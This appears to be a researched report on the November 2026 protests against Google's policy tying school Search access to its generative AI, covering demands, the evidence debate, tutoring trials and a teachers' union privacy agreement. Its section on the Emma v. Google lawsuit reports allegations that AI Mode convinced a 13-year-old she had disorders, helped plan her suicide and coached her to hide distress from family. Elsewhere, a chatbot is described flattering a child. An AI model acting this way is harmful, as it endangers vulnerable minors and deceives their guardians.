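# The arguments against Google's classroom AI at the November 2026 protests

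## What Google told schools, and the rallies of 11 November 2026

On 11 November 2026, parents, pupils, teachers and artists rallied outside Google offices in at least six American cities. They objected to the use of generative AI (software that produces text, images or other material on request) in schools. They also objected to a plan Google had announced eight days earlier, under which a school that wanted to keep generative AI from its pupils would have to do without Google Search as well. Some of their arguments concerned children's imagination or the work of school librarians, and many were about whether a company should set the terms of teaching at all.

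### Google's products in schools

Many American schools use Google's laptop, the Chromebook, together with Google's software. Google's *Advancing education* describes how a district's IT staff can manage all its Chromebooks from one place, setting policies such as blocking malicious sites. Pupils sign in with a managed account, which the district creates and controls. The account opens Google Classroom, where teachers organise assignments and class materials, along with Docs, Sheets and Drive for writing, calculating and storing files. Pupils also search the web on their Chromebooks.

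Generative AI reaches the pupil by two routes, and much of the confusion in November came from mixing them up.

One route is Gemini, Google's name for both a family of AI models and a chatbot. *New Gemini tools for students and educators* (Kirtikar, 2025) presented a version of the chatbot for schools, Gemini for Education. Gemini in Classroom brings the same technology into the platform where pupils find their homework. Gemini Notebook is a separate AI service.

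The other route is Google Search. Since 2024 Google has placed AI Overviews, or AI-written summaries, above the list of links for many searches. AI Mode replaces the list with a conversation in which an AI answers the user's question and any follow-ups. A pupil can encounter either feature without opening the Gemini chatbot. From here on, "AI search" refers to both features.

Administrators have had much more control over the Gemini chatbot than over AI search. They can turn the chatbot off at any time, Google told Education Week (2026), but Google did not offer AI-free search, meaning Google Search with AI Overviews and AI Mode switched off for a whole school or district. In August 2026 the children's media group Common Sense Media wrote in *What to Know About Google Turning On Gemini for Schools* that no parent, administrator or student could turn off the AI inside Search. That is slightly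 overstated. A user who types "-ai" after a query gets no AI answer to that query, as Eng (2026) pointed out in *Chicago parents protest Google's AI school policy*, and Los Angeles had blocked AI Mode on its pupils' devices by the start of the school year. But adding "-ai" to every query is unworkable as a school policy, and blocking AI Mode leaves AI Overviews in place.

### The announcement of 3 November

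In June 2026 Google announced that it would make Gemini available to pupils of all ages, and in August it turned the chatbot on for many pupils who used Google Classroom. Google argued that the June announcement had given schools time to prepare, but Michael Martin, the new principal of a high school in Plymouth, Ohio, told Education Week that he had learned of the change from a news story.

Weeks later New York City and Los Angeles, the two largest school districts in the country, each announced a one-year moratorium on pupils' use of generative AI. New York's covers elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles's covers every grade, on school devices. Both districts still relied on Google Search for pupils' research, according to a Yahoo Tech report by Al Landes excerpted in *Google Ties Search in Schools to Gemini* (Tsai, 2026). Google's next step ended this combination of a moratorium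 on generative AI and continued use of Search.

On 3 November Chris Phillips, Google's vice president for education, announced new controls for schools, along with new teaching features, in *Designing responsible AI for learning* (Phillips, 2026). *Google To Turn Off Google Search For K-12 Schools* (Schwartz, 2026) reproduced the central passage the same day. Gemini, Gemini Notebook, Gemini in Classroom and Google Search would be "entirely off" for pupils' accounts in American K-12 schools (kindergarten to twelfth grade) until administrators "explicitly turn them on". Google said that it had listened to schools, teachers, researchers and policymakers, and that schools should have control over AI in their classrooms. This was a real concession on the Gemini chatbot, which Google had switched on in August, leaving schools to switch it off.

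Google also used the notice to introduce Guided Learning in Search. When Google's systems recognise certain kinds of homework question, Search will take the pupil through the problem in steps without giving the answer. Google's examples were a complex physics problem and a request for help with a book report. It planned to start with a pilot in selected American schools later in November.

The day ended in an uproar because Search was on the list, and because of what Google told reporters about it. The New York Times reported in its headline that Google would turn off Search for schools that reject AI. TechSpot's *Google says AI can't be separated from Search* (2026) quotes Phillips's reason: "Search and AI are deeply integrated." He said that if a school banned AI, its pupils would lose Search and see a message from the school that Search was not available.

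Some early coverage made the condition look broader than it was. CBS News' *Google to end search access for schools that block its AI tools* (2026) lists Classroom itself among the AI tools that a school would have to enable, but Google's list had Gemini in Classroom, not Classroom itself. Two days later, in *How Will Google's New AI Search Policy Affect Schools?*, Ross (2026) explained to fellow teachers that a district refusing all of Google's AI keeps Classroom, Docs, Sheets and Drive.

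### What Google withdrew and what it kept

Within hours, politicians and the president of New York's state teachers' union accused Google of coercion. Later that day, Google clarified on social media that administrators could enable Gemini, Gemini Notebook and Search separately. A school could therefore have Search without the chatbot, but Search would still include AI.

The effect depends on what a district wants to refuse.

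| What the district decides | Position as first reported on 3 November | Position after the clarification |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts Gemini and AI search | Pupils keep Search | Pupils keep Search |
| Refuses Gemini, accepts AI search | Pupils lose Search | Pupils keep Search, with its AI features |
| Refuses all generative AI | Pupils lose Search | Pupils lose Search |

Only the middle row changed, and journalists disagreed about how to describe the change. Eng wrote that Google had partially backtracked. Google told the technology site Ars Technica that the clarification was not a change of policy. *Google clarifies school AI policy, but dispute over student searches remains* (2026), from the New York State local news site FingerLakes1.com, concluded that talk of a complete retreat went too far. That conclusion was the more accurate one. Google did drop a condition that the first reports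 had attached to Gemini, whether or not the company had ever meant to impose it, but by the evening nothing had improved for a district that banned all generative AI for its pupils.

A district that accepts AI search can choose between two versions. One resembles the Search that adults use, with AI Overviews and open-ended AI chat. The other replaces the open-ended chat with Guided Learning. A school worried mainly about pupils copying finished answers might well prefer the second version. But Gemini also powers Guided Learning, so that version does not suit a school that has ruled out generative AI.

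Two limits on the plan got too little attention. It applies only to managed accounts, so it does not govern what a child does at home with a private one. It also had not taken effect when people rallied on 11 November to try to stop it. Google had promised schools more details "in the coming months", and Ross expected the new controls in early 2027.

### The position up to early December

Google did not change its position again in the weeks that followed. On 9 November Eng asked the company why it would not offer schools AI-free search, and its representatives referred her to Phillips's notice, which does not address the question. On 13 November Carrillo (2026), in *Why is Google cutting off Search from AI-free schools?*, reported for the public broadcaster NPR that schools which did not want AI Overviews would still lose Search. On 1 December Merod (2026), in *How are schools responding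 to Google’s AI Search controversy?*, also described schools as having to choose between Search with AI and no Search.

Districts changed their behaviour. In the second half of November, AI Overviews disappeared from Google searches on pupils' laptops in Los Angeles without an announcement from the district. Members of Schools Beyond Screens, a parents' group that campaigns for limits on screen time, had spoken at a meeting of the school board's AI committee, and the summaries were gone by the following Monday. The group asked parents to film their children's screens to check, then went to the district, which confirmed the change. Bridie Lee, one of the group's leaders, told the Associated Press that it was "the talk of the playground".

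The district called the measure a temporary suspension, meant to keep what pupils see "age-appropriate and safe", but did not explain how it worked. TechSpot thought the district had probably used a third-party filter, because Google provides no setting for this, and Merod also mentions reports of a third-party app. The district's chief information officer, Jack Kelanic, described an earlier block on AI Mode to the committee. The two measures together gave pupils in Los Angeles something close to AI-free search, while staff kept their access to AI Mode. Fairfax County in Virginia has instead developed browser plug-ins that remove AI summaries from search results.

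These cases bear on Phillips's claim that Search and AI are deeply integrated. The claim may fairly describe how Google builds its product, but it does not mean that a pupil cannot have the links without the summary. Ross had made this point before the news from Los Angeles, arguing that deep integration explains why Google bundles the two but does not show that a version without generative AI is technically impossible. The districts' methods are fragile because they depend on the layout of Google's results pages, which Google can change at any time. They also do nothing about the planned controls, under which a managed account has no Search at all until an administrator turns on the version with AI.

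Chicago's officials told Eng on 9 November that they had not yet decided how to respond. Ortutay, Gecker and Mumphrey (2026), in *As Google threatens to cut schools' search access, Los Angeles blocks AI*, reported for the Associated Press that by 27 November some districts were considering dropping Google's products entirely unless the company gave them a permanent way to avoid the AI.

### The rallies

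The organisers posted their call to protest, *No Big Tech Bullies in Our Schools Protest, November 11*, on 9 November on Four Norms, a website for parents' campaigns. They named six places to meet. The date was Veterans Day, a public holiday on which many schools close, and they urged parents to bring their children.

| City | Google office | Local starting time |
|---|---|---|
| Cambridge, Massachusetts (for Boston) | 355 Main Street | 11:00 am |
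| New York City | St. John's Terminal, 550 Washington Street | 3:00 pm |
| Portland, Oregon | 555 SW Morrison Street | 1:00 pm |
| Chicago | 309 N Morgan Street | 4:00 pm |
| Boulder, Colorado | 2930 Pearl Street | 4:00 pm |
| Los Angeles (Venice) | 340 Main Street | 3:30 pm |

Eight groups signed the call. Several were local or state groups: Illinois Families for Public Schools, the Massachusetts AI Action Network and OR Unplugged in Oregon. The others were Schools Beyond Screens, the Distraction Free Schools Policy Project, Turning Life On, the AI Moratorium Coalition (AIM) and Comix Action. AIM is the alliance that organised the New York rally. Comix Action, a group of comics creators active in political campaigns, was the only signatory made up of artists.

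The organisers summed up their grievance by saying that Google had told schools to accept its AI or lose Search. Six days after the clarification, this was still true of AI search but no longer true of Gemini. AIM was more specific in *Tell Google* (2026), its own invitation to New Yorkers, where it complained that AI Mode and AI Overviews were part of every public-school pupil's Google account in the city. If so, children whose schools had just told them not to use generative AI could come across it in an ordinary search. Both calls to protest also mentioned a lawsuit that a pupil's family had brought against Google the week before.

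Accounts differ on whether the rallies took place in six cities or seven. Carrillo and Schmitz (2026), in *Google employees protest AI in schools policy*, counted six, the same number as the organisers. Pak (2026), in *New Yorkers protest Google's "A.i." policies for schools*, published on the site Photo Book NYC the day after the rally, named all six and added Durham, presumably the one in North Carolina. Durham may have been added late, because the organisers had offered to list any other city where a few parents could gather outside a Google office. Without a second source for Durham, six is the safer figure.

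Greg Pak is also the source for most of what follows about New York. He is a member of Comix Action, one of the groups behind the rallies, and he openly sides with the protesters in his report, putting "A.i." in quotation marks throughout and praising the mood of the event. His photographs and list of speakers are useful evidence of who came and what they said, but much weaker evidence of how the wider public felt. The construction workers he saw cheering from across the street are not enough to support his remark that everyone hates AI.

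Pak put the New York crowd at about 50, which is small for the city with the largest school system in the country, and gave no figures for the other cities. The organisers had not aimed high, telling supporters that ten parents with signs made a story and fifty made a movement. The New York protesters came from AIM, Comix Action, parents' groups, the Alliance for Quality Education, New York Communities for Change, a librarians' group called Librarians Equal Equity, and Class Struggle Education Workers, whose members held signs attacking the city's teachers' union for working with AI companies. Many had brought small children. One child's sign read "Google makes you stoopid", with eyes drawn into the two Os.

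Two politicians spoke through a bullhorn. Andrew Gounardes, a state senator, said he had turned against educational technology when his children started school. He is promoting a bill, the New York Focus Act, to regulate screens and AI in classrooms. David Siffert, newly elected to the state assembly, also wanted regulation but was not very worried about schools losing Search. Siffert said they could drop Google entirely and find another search service. This went further than the request NPR reported from parents and educators across the protests, who wanted Google to let schools have Search without AI.

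Naomi Sacks and Ethan Sacks spoke for Comix Action. A four-year-old girl, who according to Pak was the youngest person ever to speak at an AIM rally, said she did not want AI to replace her school. Kelly Clancy of AIM talked about the pupil in the lawsuit and then about her own child. She said the AI search in Google Classroom had talked to her child like a flattering chatbot. It is hard to tell from Pak's summary whether this was AI Mode or Gemini in Classroom. A school can refuse Gemini in Classroom and still use Search, but under Google's plan it cannot use Search without the AI that comes with it.

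## What the protesters demanded, and the safety case behind it

The people who rallied on 11 November agreed more about what they opposed than about what they wanted. Between them, they demanded AI-free search, a moratorium on generative AI, a complete break with Google, and workers' control of technology. Google could satisfy some of the protesters by adding one setting, but that would not meet the demands of others.

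### Four demands

Supporters of AI-free search made the smallest demand, a setting that would let each school turn the AI off or leave it on.

School authorities decide whether to impose a moratorium. New York City had already announced one for its elementary and middle schools, so AIM had turned to the high schools, where the city was planning pilot programmes. Google was funding several of these pilots, according to AIM's invitation, *Tell Google*, and Pak urged his readers to press the mayor, Zohran Mamdani, to cancel them. AIM's slogan for the day, "Get AI out of NYC Schools", went further than a temporary moratorium. The coalition also objected to the use of children's personal data and to pollution from data centres, and both objections would still apply after a year.

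David Siffert, the assembly member-elect, was willing to stop using Google. Changing the search engine is a fairly small step, and schools were already considering other providers by 1 December, according to ABC News' *Google faces lawsuit from parents over AI in schools* (2026), an Associated Press story. Dropping Google entirely would also mean replacing Chromebooks, Classroom and Docs, which is a much bigger job. A district that changed its search engine would also have to find one without AI answers of its own.

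Class Struggle Education Workers wanted "workers control of tech", in the words of one sign. A sign beside it, from Revolutionary Internationalist Youth, read "No to Google dictatorship". In socialist usage, workers' control means that the people who do the work run the enterprise in place of its owners. Neither a school board vote nor a change to Google's settings could bring that about.

The national organisers chose wording that suited all of these groups. On Four Norms, they urged school boards and elected officials to stop giving technology companies more say in public schools than they give the people who know the children. They made no specific request to Google.

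Suppose that Google offered AI-free search tomorrow.

| Demand | Who would have to act | What AI-free search would change |
|---|---|---|
| AI-free search | Google | Google would have met the demand |
| Moratorium on generative AI | School boards, cities, states | The demand would stand wherever pupils still use generative AI, and schools could comply without losing Search |
| Leaving Google | School districts | The immediate reason would go, but distrust of the company would remain |
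| Workers' control of technology | Well beyond schools or Google | Nothing |

The demands for AI-free search and a moratorium support each other, because AI-free search would let a district ban generative AI without losing Search. The demand to leave Google fits less well with AI-free search, because it makes little sense to ask a company for a better product while arranging to drop it. The two may still work together as tactics, since Google has more reason to listen to a district that might leave. Jack Kelanic, the Los Angeles information officer, drew applause at the school board's AI committee when he said that his district was not bound to Google's products.

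An option and a ban conflict more sharply. AI-free search would leave the decision to each school or district, so it would not help a parent whose district is happy with the AI. On 1 December parents from eight states asked a federal court in Marshall, Texas, to order Google to "eliminate" Gemini from its education products. They seek no money. If they won, schools that want Gemini would lose it too, though a plaintiff who believes that the product harms children would presumably not see that as a drawback. Google said that it would review the claims and that it already gives schools control over the technology in their classrooms.

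### The Google employees' petition

Some Google employees took up the narrowest demand. Washenko (2026) reported in *Employees call out Google over AI Search in schools* on 19 November, eight days after the rallies, that the Alphabet Workers Union objected to Google bundling AI with Search. The union had launched a petition, "Let Students Search", asking Google to let schools turn off the AI features in Search without losing the rest of it. It addressed the petition to Sundar Pichai, who runs Google and its parent company Alphabet; Elizabeth Hamon Reid, the head of Search; and Chris Phillips, who had announced the plan.

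*More than 500 Google workers petition over schools Search rule* (Young, 2026) reports that more than 500 employees had signed the petition by 25 November. Bloomberg later put the figure at more than 540, counting contractors. That is a tiny share of Alphabet's workforce, though some other employees may have hesitated to sign a public complaint about their employer.

The petitioners argued on principle that the plan goes against Google's stated mission of opening the world's information to everyone, and that teachers should decide for themselves how AI enters their lessons. The union was also worried about jobs, because the people who build and support Google's education products would suffer if schools lost trust in the company and took their business elsewhere. Rob Rose, a software engineer on the education team, said that the damage "lands on the workers".

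The petitioners want Google to give way so that schools will stay, whereas Siffert would be content to see schools leave. They also did not ask for a moratorium, and their reported case is not about the AI's safety. Their petition does weaken the idea that only outsiders who misunderstand Search think the links can be separated from the AI, but the signatories did not publish an engineering assessment.

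A Google spokesperson told the education news site EdSurge that the approach "isn't final" and that the company would keep listening to feedback, but neither statement commits Google to anything.

### Who has to prove what

The separate demands share a general argument that nobody should use a product on children until its supplier has shown that it benefits them. The organisers never set this out formally, but one of their suggested signs read "Our Kids Are Not Your Beta Testers" (people who try out unfinished software). In a letter asking federal agencies to investigate Google, several members of Congress accused the company of treating pupils as "guinea pigs".

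The strongest version of the argument begins with the pupils, who have to attend school and use the laptop it gives them. They are too young to weigh the risks, and their parents may not know what the laptop can do. The supplier knows the product best, profits when schools adopt it and has the means to test it. Any harm may be severe and take months to appear, whereas a school that waits loses little, because it has managed without the product so far. The supplier should therefore produce its evidence before children use the product, and the school should refuse the product if there is none.

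The argument matters most when there is little evidence. In August Google switched its chatbot on for many pupils, and it stayed on unless objectors could give a school a reason to switch it off. The protesters want a lack of evidence to be a reason to keep it off. Google's November plan partly meets that demand because schools will no longer get AI by default, but an administrator will still need no evidence to turn it on.

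The organisers weakened their case by overstating it. They wrote on Four Norms that there was "no evidence" that Chromebooks, Google Classroom or Gemini had improved learning, and cited nothing in support. A single sound study with a positive result would refute a claim that broad. They also pointed to falling test scores, which could have many causes besides laptops. Both claims were unnecessary, because the burden-of-proof argument depends only on Google not yet having provided enough evidence.

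The demand for proof of benefit can still be challenged. Schools rarely require such proof before they buy a textbook, and few of the protesters who wanted the list of links back had asked whether ordinary web search improves learning. Applied evenly, the rule might exclude much of what schools already use. Critics can reply that the standard should rise with the risk, and that software which can hold a private conversation with a child for months deserves more suspicion than a textbook. That is a good reply, but it means the critics must give some evidence of risk before they can demand proof of benefit.

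Another difficulty is that a supplier can't meet the standard unless pupils use the tool, since that is the only way to find out whether it helps them. AIM opposed New York's high school pilots, and if its members reject every trial, they are asking for proof while preventing anyone from obtaining it. They would have a stronger case if they objected to who pays. A small trial with parental consent, independent researchers and results that Google cannot suppress would be quite different from a pilot that Google funds. A moratorium has the same weakness, because the district will know no more at the end of the year if nobody collects evidence during it. If the tool does help, pupils go without that help while the district waits, which is where defenders of AI in schools begin their argument.

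Benefit and safety are also separate questions, though the slogans don't distinguish them. A trial might find that average marks rose while a few vulnerable pupils came to serious harm. Small trials are bad at detecting rare harms. If 1,000 pupils use a tool and none suffers a particular harm, the usual 95 per cent upper limit on the true rate is still about 3 in 1,000 (roughly three divided by the number of pupils). Among a million pupils, that limit would mean about 3,000 cases. So proof of benefit would not be enough by itself, and no pilot of ordinary size could rule out the rare, serious harms that most alarmed the protesters.

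Guadalupe Hayes-Mota, who directs the bioethics programme at Santa Clara University, makes a more workable demand. In KQED's *Google Updates Suicide, Self-Harm Safeguards in Gemini as AI Lawsuits Mount*, Hayes-Mota asks for proof that chatbot developers use clinically validated guidelines when a user's mental health is at issue. An outside expert could check that without waiting years for classroom results.

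### Emma v. Google

Much of the urgency at the rallies came from a lawsuit about a 13-year-old girl. Her parents are suing Google and Alphabet under pseudonyms in the Superior Court of Santa Clara County, California, and call her Emma. No court has ruled on their allegations.

The organisers gave two wrong dates for the family's lawsuit. On Four Norms they said the family filed the day after Google's announcement, which would be Wednesday 4 November, and AIM said Thursday. The family's lawyers also give 4 November on their case page, EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026). But a report by the news agency AFP, BNN Bloomberg's *Google sued over suicide-related AI chats on school computer* (2026), says the family filed on Monday, as does the New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *Parents Sue Google Over AI Safety Risks On School Chromebooks* (2026). Monday 2 November is the better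 date, and the lawyers probably made the suit public on Wednesday. Bot Mutiny's *Parents Sue Google Over Gemini on School Chromebook* (2026), a summary of the complaint on a small website, gives the same sequence. The family therefore sued the day before Google announced its plan, and cannot have been responding to it.

Emma was in the seventh grade in Charlotte, North Carolina. Her school had blocked the Gemini app and ChatGPT, but she could still use Google Search on her school Chromebook. Her lawyers allege that she never went looking for a chatbot and that Google's AI appeared one day in answer to an ordinary search. They say she began using AI Mode heavily in December 2025 and was exchanging thousands of messages a month with it by March 2026. They allege that the AI convinced her that she had several serious psychological disorders, helped her plan to end her life and coached her in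 hiding her distress from her family.

On 17 March, monitoring software from another company raised an alarm about a document she was writing. According to her lawyers, the school had set up the software incorrectly, and the alert went to a counsellor who had left nine months earlier but still warned the parents. The parents intervened that evening. Emma survived and now sees a therapist every week. The family alleges that Google's own products never raised an alarm, and that Google withholds full chat records from schools and parents, though it gives such records to adults with private accounts.

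Bot Mutiny counts eight legal claims. Two, one over the AI's design and one over a failure to warn, rest on strict liability, under which a company is liable for a defective product even if it took care. Three allege negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. The others are fraudulent concealment, negligent infliction of emotional distress and a breach of California's Companion Chatbot Law, which took effect in 2026. The family also alleges that Google's leaders knew that the model released that December, Gemini 3 Flash, was dangerous and rushed it out to keep up with competitors. As evidence, they cite tests by KORA, a non-profit research initiative, in which the model reportedly handled teenagers' mental health problems appropriately only 7 per cent of the time.

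The protesters want the burden of proof to be on Google, but in court the family has to show that Google did wrong and that this caused Emma's crisis. Causation may be the hardest part to prove. Her heavy use of AI Mode and her decline began in the same month, which could mean that the AI made her ill or that she turned to it as she was becoming ill. Her lawyers point out that she had no history of mental illness. The full chat records, which are not public, would be much better evidence than the timing.

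Google told AFP that it was reviewing the claims and took them very seriously, and that AI Mode has safeguards against self-harm and against attempts to get round them. Andrew Liddell, one of the family's lawyers, replied that Emma had been able to keep going back. Google might also use a defence from an earlier case. In May it asked a court to dismiss a father's suit over his son's death, arguing that a chatbot's changing output is not a suitable target for product liability, as Mealey's reported in *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026). If a court accepted that argument in Emma's case, the strict liability claims would be at risk, but the fraudulent concealment claim might survive.

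AIM cited the family's case in its invitation, together with Common Sense Media's tests of AI search. Part of the story supports the protesters even if the family never proves that the AI caused the crisis. The school blocked two chatbots, but a pupil reached a third through the search box on a laptop that the school required her to use. AI-free search would close this gap.

Google could reply that its new plan closes the gap in another way. AFP reported that Google would not turn off the AI features in Search by default, but this was a mistake, because Search itself will be off by default and the features with it. A school that turns Search back on can choose the version with Guided Learning, which has no open-ended chat. If Emma's school had been able to choose that version, she would not have had the kind of conversation her parents describe, at least not through Search on her school account.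 Her case is therefore stronger evidence against AI Mode than against every use of AI in Search. It is little evidence about AI Overviews, and none about whether Guided Learning is safe, since Google had not yet introduced Guided Learning.

Liddell wants more than a new setting. He told AFP that schools should turn Search off until Google removes AI Mode or ensures that "every single student is always safe" when using AI. No supplier could meet the second condition. In the meantime, pupils would be without Google Search, the outcome AIM had called blackmail when Google proposed it.

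## The case for AI in schools, from Google, officials and teachers' unions

Much of the case for AI in schools rests on the argument that children will use it anyway, so they should learn it where a teacher can guide them and an administrator can set limits. A pupil who loses access to Google Search at school, for example, can still open it at home on a private account, with all its AI features.

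Supporters of AI in schools want different things. Google wants pupils to have Search with AI included. New York's education department has argued for teaching pupils to use AI well. The main teachers' unions have focused on AI for teachers, under contract, and would keep it away from the youngest children altogether.

### Google's reasons

Google says its November plan gives schools more choice, Ortutay and colleagues report. Pupils will get no Google AI on their school accounts unless someone at the school or district decides they should.

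Google's case that AI helps pupils learn rests mainly on Guided Learning, which Phillips introduced as a way "to foster critical thinking". The feature responds to the most common complaint about AI and homework, that pupils copy what it gives them. It takes a problem in steps, and it also asks questions and offers interactive exercises, according to IT之家's *谷歌调整K-12教育AI政策* (2026), a Chinese technology site's account of the announcement. Google plans to collect feedback from teachers in the pilot schools before extending the feature to others. Teachers can say whether Guided Learning suits their lessons and whether pupils find ways round it. Google would also need a comparison group that works without the feature to find out whether pupils learn more with it.

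Google's claims about safety are more general, such as its reply to the Emma lawsuit that AI Mode has safeguards. Its best argument is probably that an adult chooses which AI features a child can use on a school account, whereas the school has no control over AI search on a private account. That is a real advantage if the school can see what the child and the AI write to each other, but Emma's family alleges that schools cannot see all of it.

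Google has said least about why the AI must stay in Search. Phillips's remark that the two are deeply integrated does not explain why Google built them that way. Eng cites an older answer from 2025, when Axios asked why users could not turn off AI Overviews for good. Mara Harris, a Google representative, replied that people find them "so helpful that they come back and search on Google more often".

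Return visits are reasonable evidence that people like AI Overviews, but Harris was talking about users in general. An adult looking up a shop's opening hours loses nothing by getting them in one line, whereas a pupil researching the causes of a war is supposed to do the reading, and may like the summary because it lets them skip it.

Google could argue more convincingly that no version of Search is strictly free of AI, because it has used machine learning to rank results for years. It could add that a separate version for schools would cost money to test and maintain, and might fall behind the main one. These are fair points, but they don't show that Google is unable to leave out the AI-written text, which is all that supporters of AI-free search are asking for.

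Google gave Eng no reason in November, so schools do not know whether the obstacle is technical, financial or commercial. They could offer to pay for a version that is expensive to maintain, but if Google made a commercial decision, schools would have little to offer except remaining customers.

### Pupils who already use AI

New York City's education department made its case for AI in schools in April 2026, months before the city announced its moratorium. Parents and advocates had rallied against the department's draft AI guidelines and asked for a two-year pause. *Mamdani allies urge him to issue moratorium on AI in schools* (Touré, 2026) quotes a department spokesperson, Nicole Brownstein, who replied that many pupils and teachers "are already engaging with AI in their lives". She said schools therefore had to teach AI literacy safely, without losing sight of original thinking, and prepare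 pupils for the workplace of the future. The department's governing body was due to vote that month on the city's first high school devoted to AI.

AI literacy means knowing roughly how these tools work, when they are likely to be wrong and when not to use them. Children don't learn this just by using a chatbot, because its wrong answers read as smoothly as its right ones. A parent who knows the subject may catch a mistake, but many children don't have such a parent around. On this view, a school that bans AI does nothing about the unsupervised evening use that worries it most, and it loses the chance to teach pupils to doubt a chatbot's answers.

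Pupils' existing use of a product is not enough to justify schools supplying it. Pupils also use phones, which many schools keep out of lessons. The comparison is imperfect, since few people think children need lessons in operating a phone, but it shows that the department's argument depends on schools teaching AI literacy, which requires planned lessons and a teacher who understands the tool.

The argument for AI literacy doesn't fit AI Overviews well, because they appear whether or not a teacher has planned a lesson around them. A good lesson might have pupils spend an hour checking an AI summary against the web pages it draws on. The teacher would then want the summaries off when the class went back to ordinary research. The easiest way to do that would be a setting that turns them off, which Google declines to provide, so an official who believes in AI literacy has a reason to want AI-free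 search too.

The argument about preparing pupils for work depends heavily on age. A pupil of 17 may need to use AI in a job next year. A child of eight will reach 18 in about 2036, and Google only introduced AI Overviews in 2024, so nobody can say which product that child should practise on. Reading closely, writing clearly and checking claims are more likely to be useful by then. New York's eventual policy, a moratorium for younger pupils and pilots in high schools, fits this reasoning better than a single rule for every age would.

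Some of the support for AI in New York was for its use by teachers rather than pupils. Touré recalls that Zohran Mamdani, before he became mayor, told business leaders that AI could help prepare lesson plans. He later said it should supplement teachers and never replace them.

### Help for pupils without a tutor

Another argument is that removing chatbots from school laptops would mostly hurt pupils who have no other help with homework. A pupil who gets stuck on algebra in the evening may have a paid tutor or a parent who remembers the subject. For a pupil with neither, the chatbot may be the only thing that can explain the next step.

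Google's researchers and Eedi, a British maths platform, used a version of this argument to justify a trial they reported in 2025 in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*. They reasoned that one-to-one tutoring works well but costs too much to give to everyone. They recruited 165 pupils at five secondary schools in the United Kingdom. Some received help by chat from a human tutor. For others, LearnLM, a model Google had trained for teaching, drafted the messages, and an expert tutor checked each one and could rewrite it before the pupil saw it. The tutors approved about 76 per cent of the drafts unchanged or with only a character or two altered.

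The pupils who had help from LearnLM did at least as well on every measure as those who worked with a human tutor alone. They solved 66.2 per cent of new problems in the next topic, against 60.7 per cent for the other group. The researchers called the trial exploratory, and with so few pupils the gap could easily shrink or grow in a larger one. The result is still impressive because LearnLM was compared with real tutoring rather than a worksheet. The trial shows that Google's model can draft good tutoring, but a tutor read every message, so it is still unknown how pupils would do if nobody checked them.

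De Simone and colleagues tested a general-purpose chatbot, Microsoft Copilot, in Nigeria for the World Bank and published the results in 2025 as *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*. Pupils in their first year of senior secondary school used the chatbot to practise English in after-school sessions over six weeks, with teachers in the room. The researchers chose at random which pupils could take part. Those offered a place scored 0.23 standard deviations higher in English than those who were not, enough to lift a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 59th percentile. On the whole test, which also covered digital skills and knowledge of AI, the gain was 0.31 standard deviations.

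The control group had no extra sessions, so part of the gain may have come from the additional hours of supervised English rather than from the chatbot. Pupils at every level benefited, but those who started with better marks gained more. This complicates the argument from access, because a tool can help pupils who have no tutor and still leave them further behind their classmates.

Neither trial tested anything like AI search. In both, pupils used AI to practise a set subject with an adult involved. A pupil who types a question into Google and reads the AI Overview has no tutor, no set task and often no further work to do. Guided Learning is much closer to what the trials tested, so they give Google some reason to expect good results from it. They don't support the claim that a school should have to accept AI Overviews to keep the links. The wider evidence on AI in education is also less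 favourable than these two trials. Eng cites a 2026 Brookings Institution report which concluded that the risks for children currently outweigh the benefits.

### The unions' agreement with Anthropic

On Tuesday 10 November, the day before the New York rally, the American Federation of Teachers (AFT) and its New York City affiliate, the United Federation of Teachers (UFT), announced an agreement with Anthropic, the company that makes the AI system Claude. Pak incorrectly dates the announcement to the morning of the rally. The agreement took effect immediately, as Modan (2026) reported in *Anthropic enters student AI privacy agreement with teachers unions*.

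The agreement concerns Claude for Teachers, which Anthropic launched in July and offers free to verified schoolteachers. Anthropic restricts the product to educators aged 18 and over, so the agreement doesn't bring AI into the classroom for pupils to use themselves. However, teachers may type in or upload information about their pupils.

NJTODAY.NEWS's *Teachers unions sign binding AI safety and privacy agreement with Anthropic* (2026) lists the agreement's main principles. Anthropic may use pupils' data only for authorised educational purposes, and may never sell it or use it for targeted advertising. Teachers remain in charge of teaching and of other decisions with serious consequences. The company must explain in plain language how its products work, what data they collect and what their limitations are. These terms apply automatically to Anthropic's existing contracts with school districts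 that use Claude for Teachers, and the AFT (2026) expects them to be enforceable in thousands of schools.

The terms follow the National Academy for AI Instruction's *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools* (2026), which Microsoft had accepted in September. Anthropic's version may differ in places. Under the September text, a company's duties include the following:

| Subject | What the company must do | Exception or detail |
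|---|---|---|
| Training AI models | Keep pupils' and teachers' data out of training | It may use some data to detect dangers such as self-harm or grooming |
| Deletion | Delete data from active systems within 180 days of a school's request | It may keep what the law requires |
| Decisions | Allow human review or approval of decisions an AI makes for pupils and teachers | It must also publish the product's known limitations |
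| Changing supplier | Let schools export their data in standard formats | It must identify and justify anything it leaves out |
| Length of agreement | Comply for two years, after which both sides must renew in writing | The ban on training continues indefinitely |

The export rule addresses lock-in, which is dependence on one supplier that makes leaving costly even when its terms get worse. Many districts are locked in to Google through Chromebooks and Classroom.

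Some of the protections are weaker than they look. A company may use technical data about how people use its product to improve it, once it has removed identifying details. In *Microsoft Agrees to New Student Privacy Protections for AI*, Sparks (2026) explains that AI models can often identify people from supposedly anonymous data by combining facts from different places. She also reports that Anthropic clarified in August that a teacher who uploads pupils' work without further approval from the district might breach the federal law on education records. The November agreement works through contracts with districts, so it may not help a teacher who signs up alone.

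Google is not a party to the agreement. If it signed the same standard, the dispute about Search would probably continue, because the standard covers AI products designed mainly for education and explicitly excludes general-purpose search. It would presumably cover Gemini for Education but not AI Overviews or AI Mode. Guided Learning in Search is harder to classify because Google designed it for pupils but built it into a general product.

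The standard also doesn't meet the protesters' demand for proof of benefit. Microsoft's *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools*, a summary for schools and parents, lists ten protections, none of which requires a company to show that pupils learn more with its product. One requires an independent study, but as part of a commitment to fairness and accessibility.

### Bargaining or collaboration

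Randi Weingarten, the AFT's president, argues that the unions had to act because governments had not. Federal privacy law predates generative AI, and she sees almost no federal or state regulation of AI. In the AFT announcement of the Microsoft agreement, she said anything short of legally enforceable terms was "simply a wish list". Fortune (2026) reported that districts that adopt the terms can cancel a contract and seek damages if the company breaks them. Weingarten still wants legislation and regards the agreements as a first step towards it.

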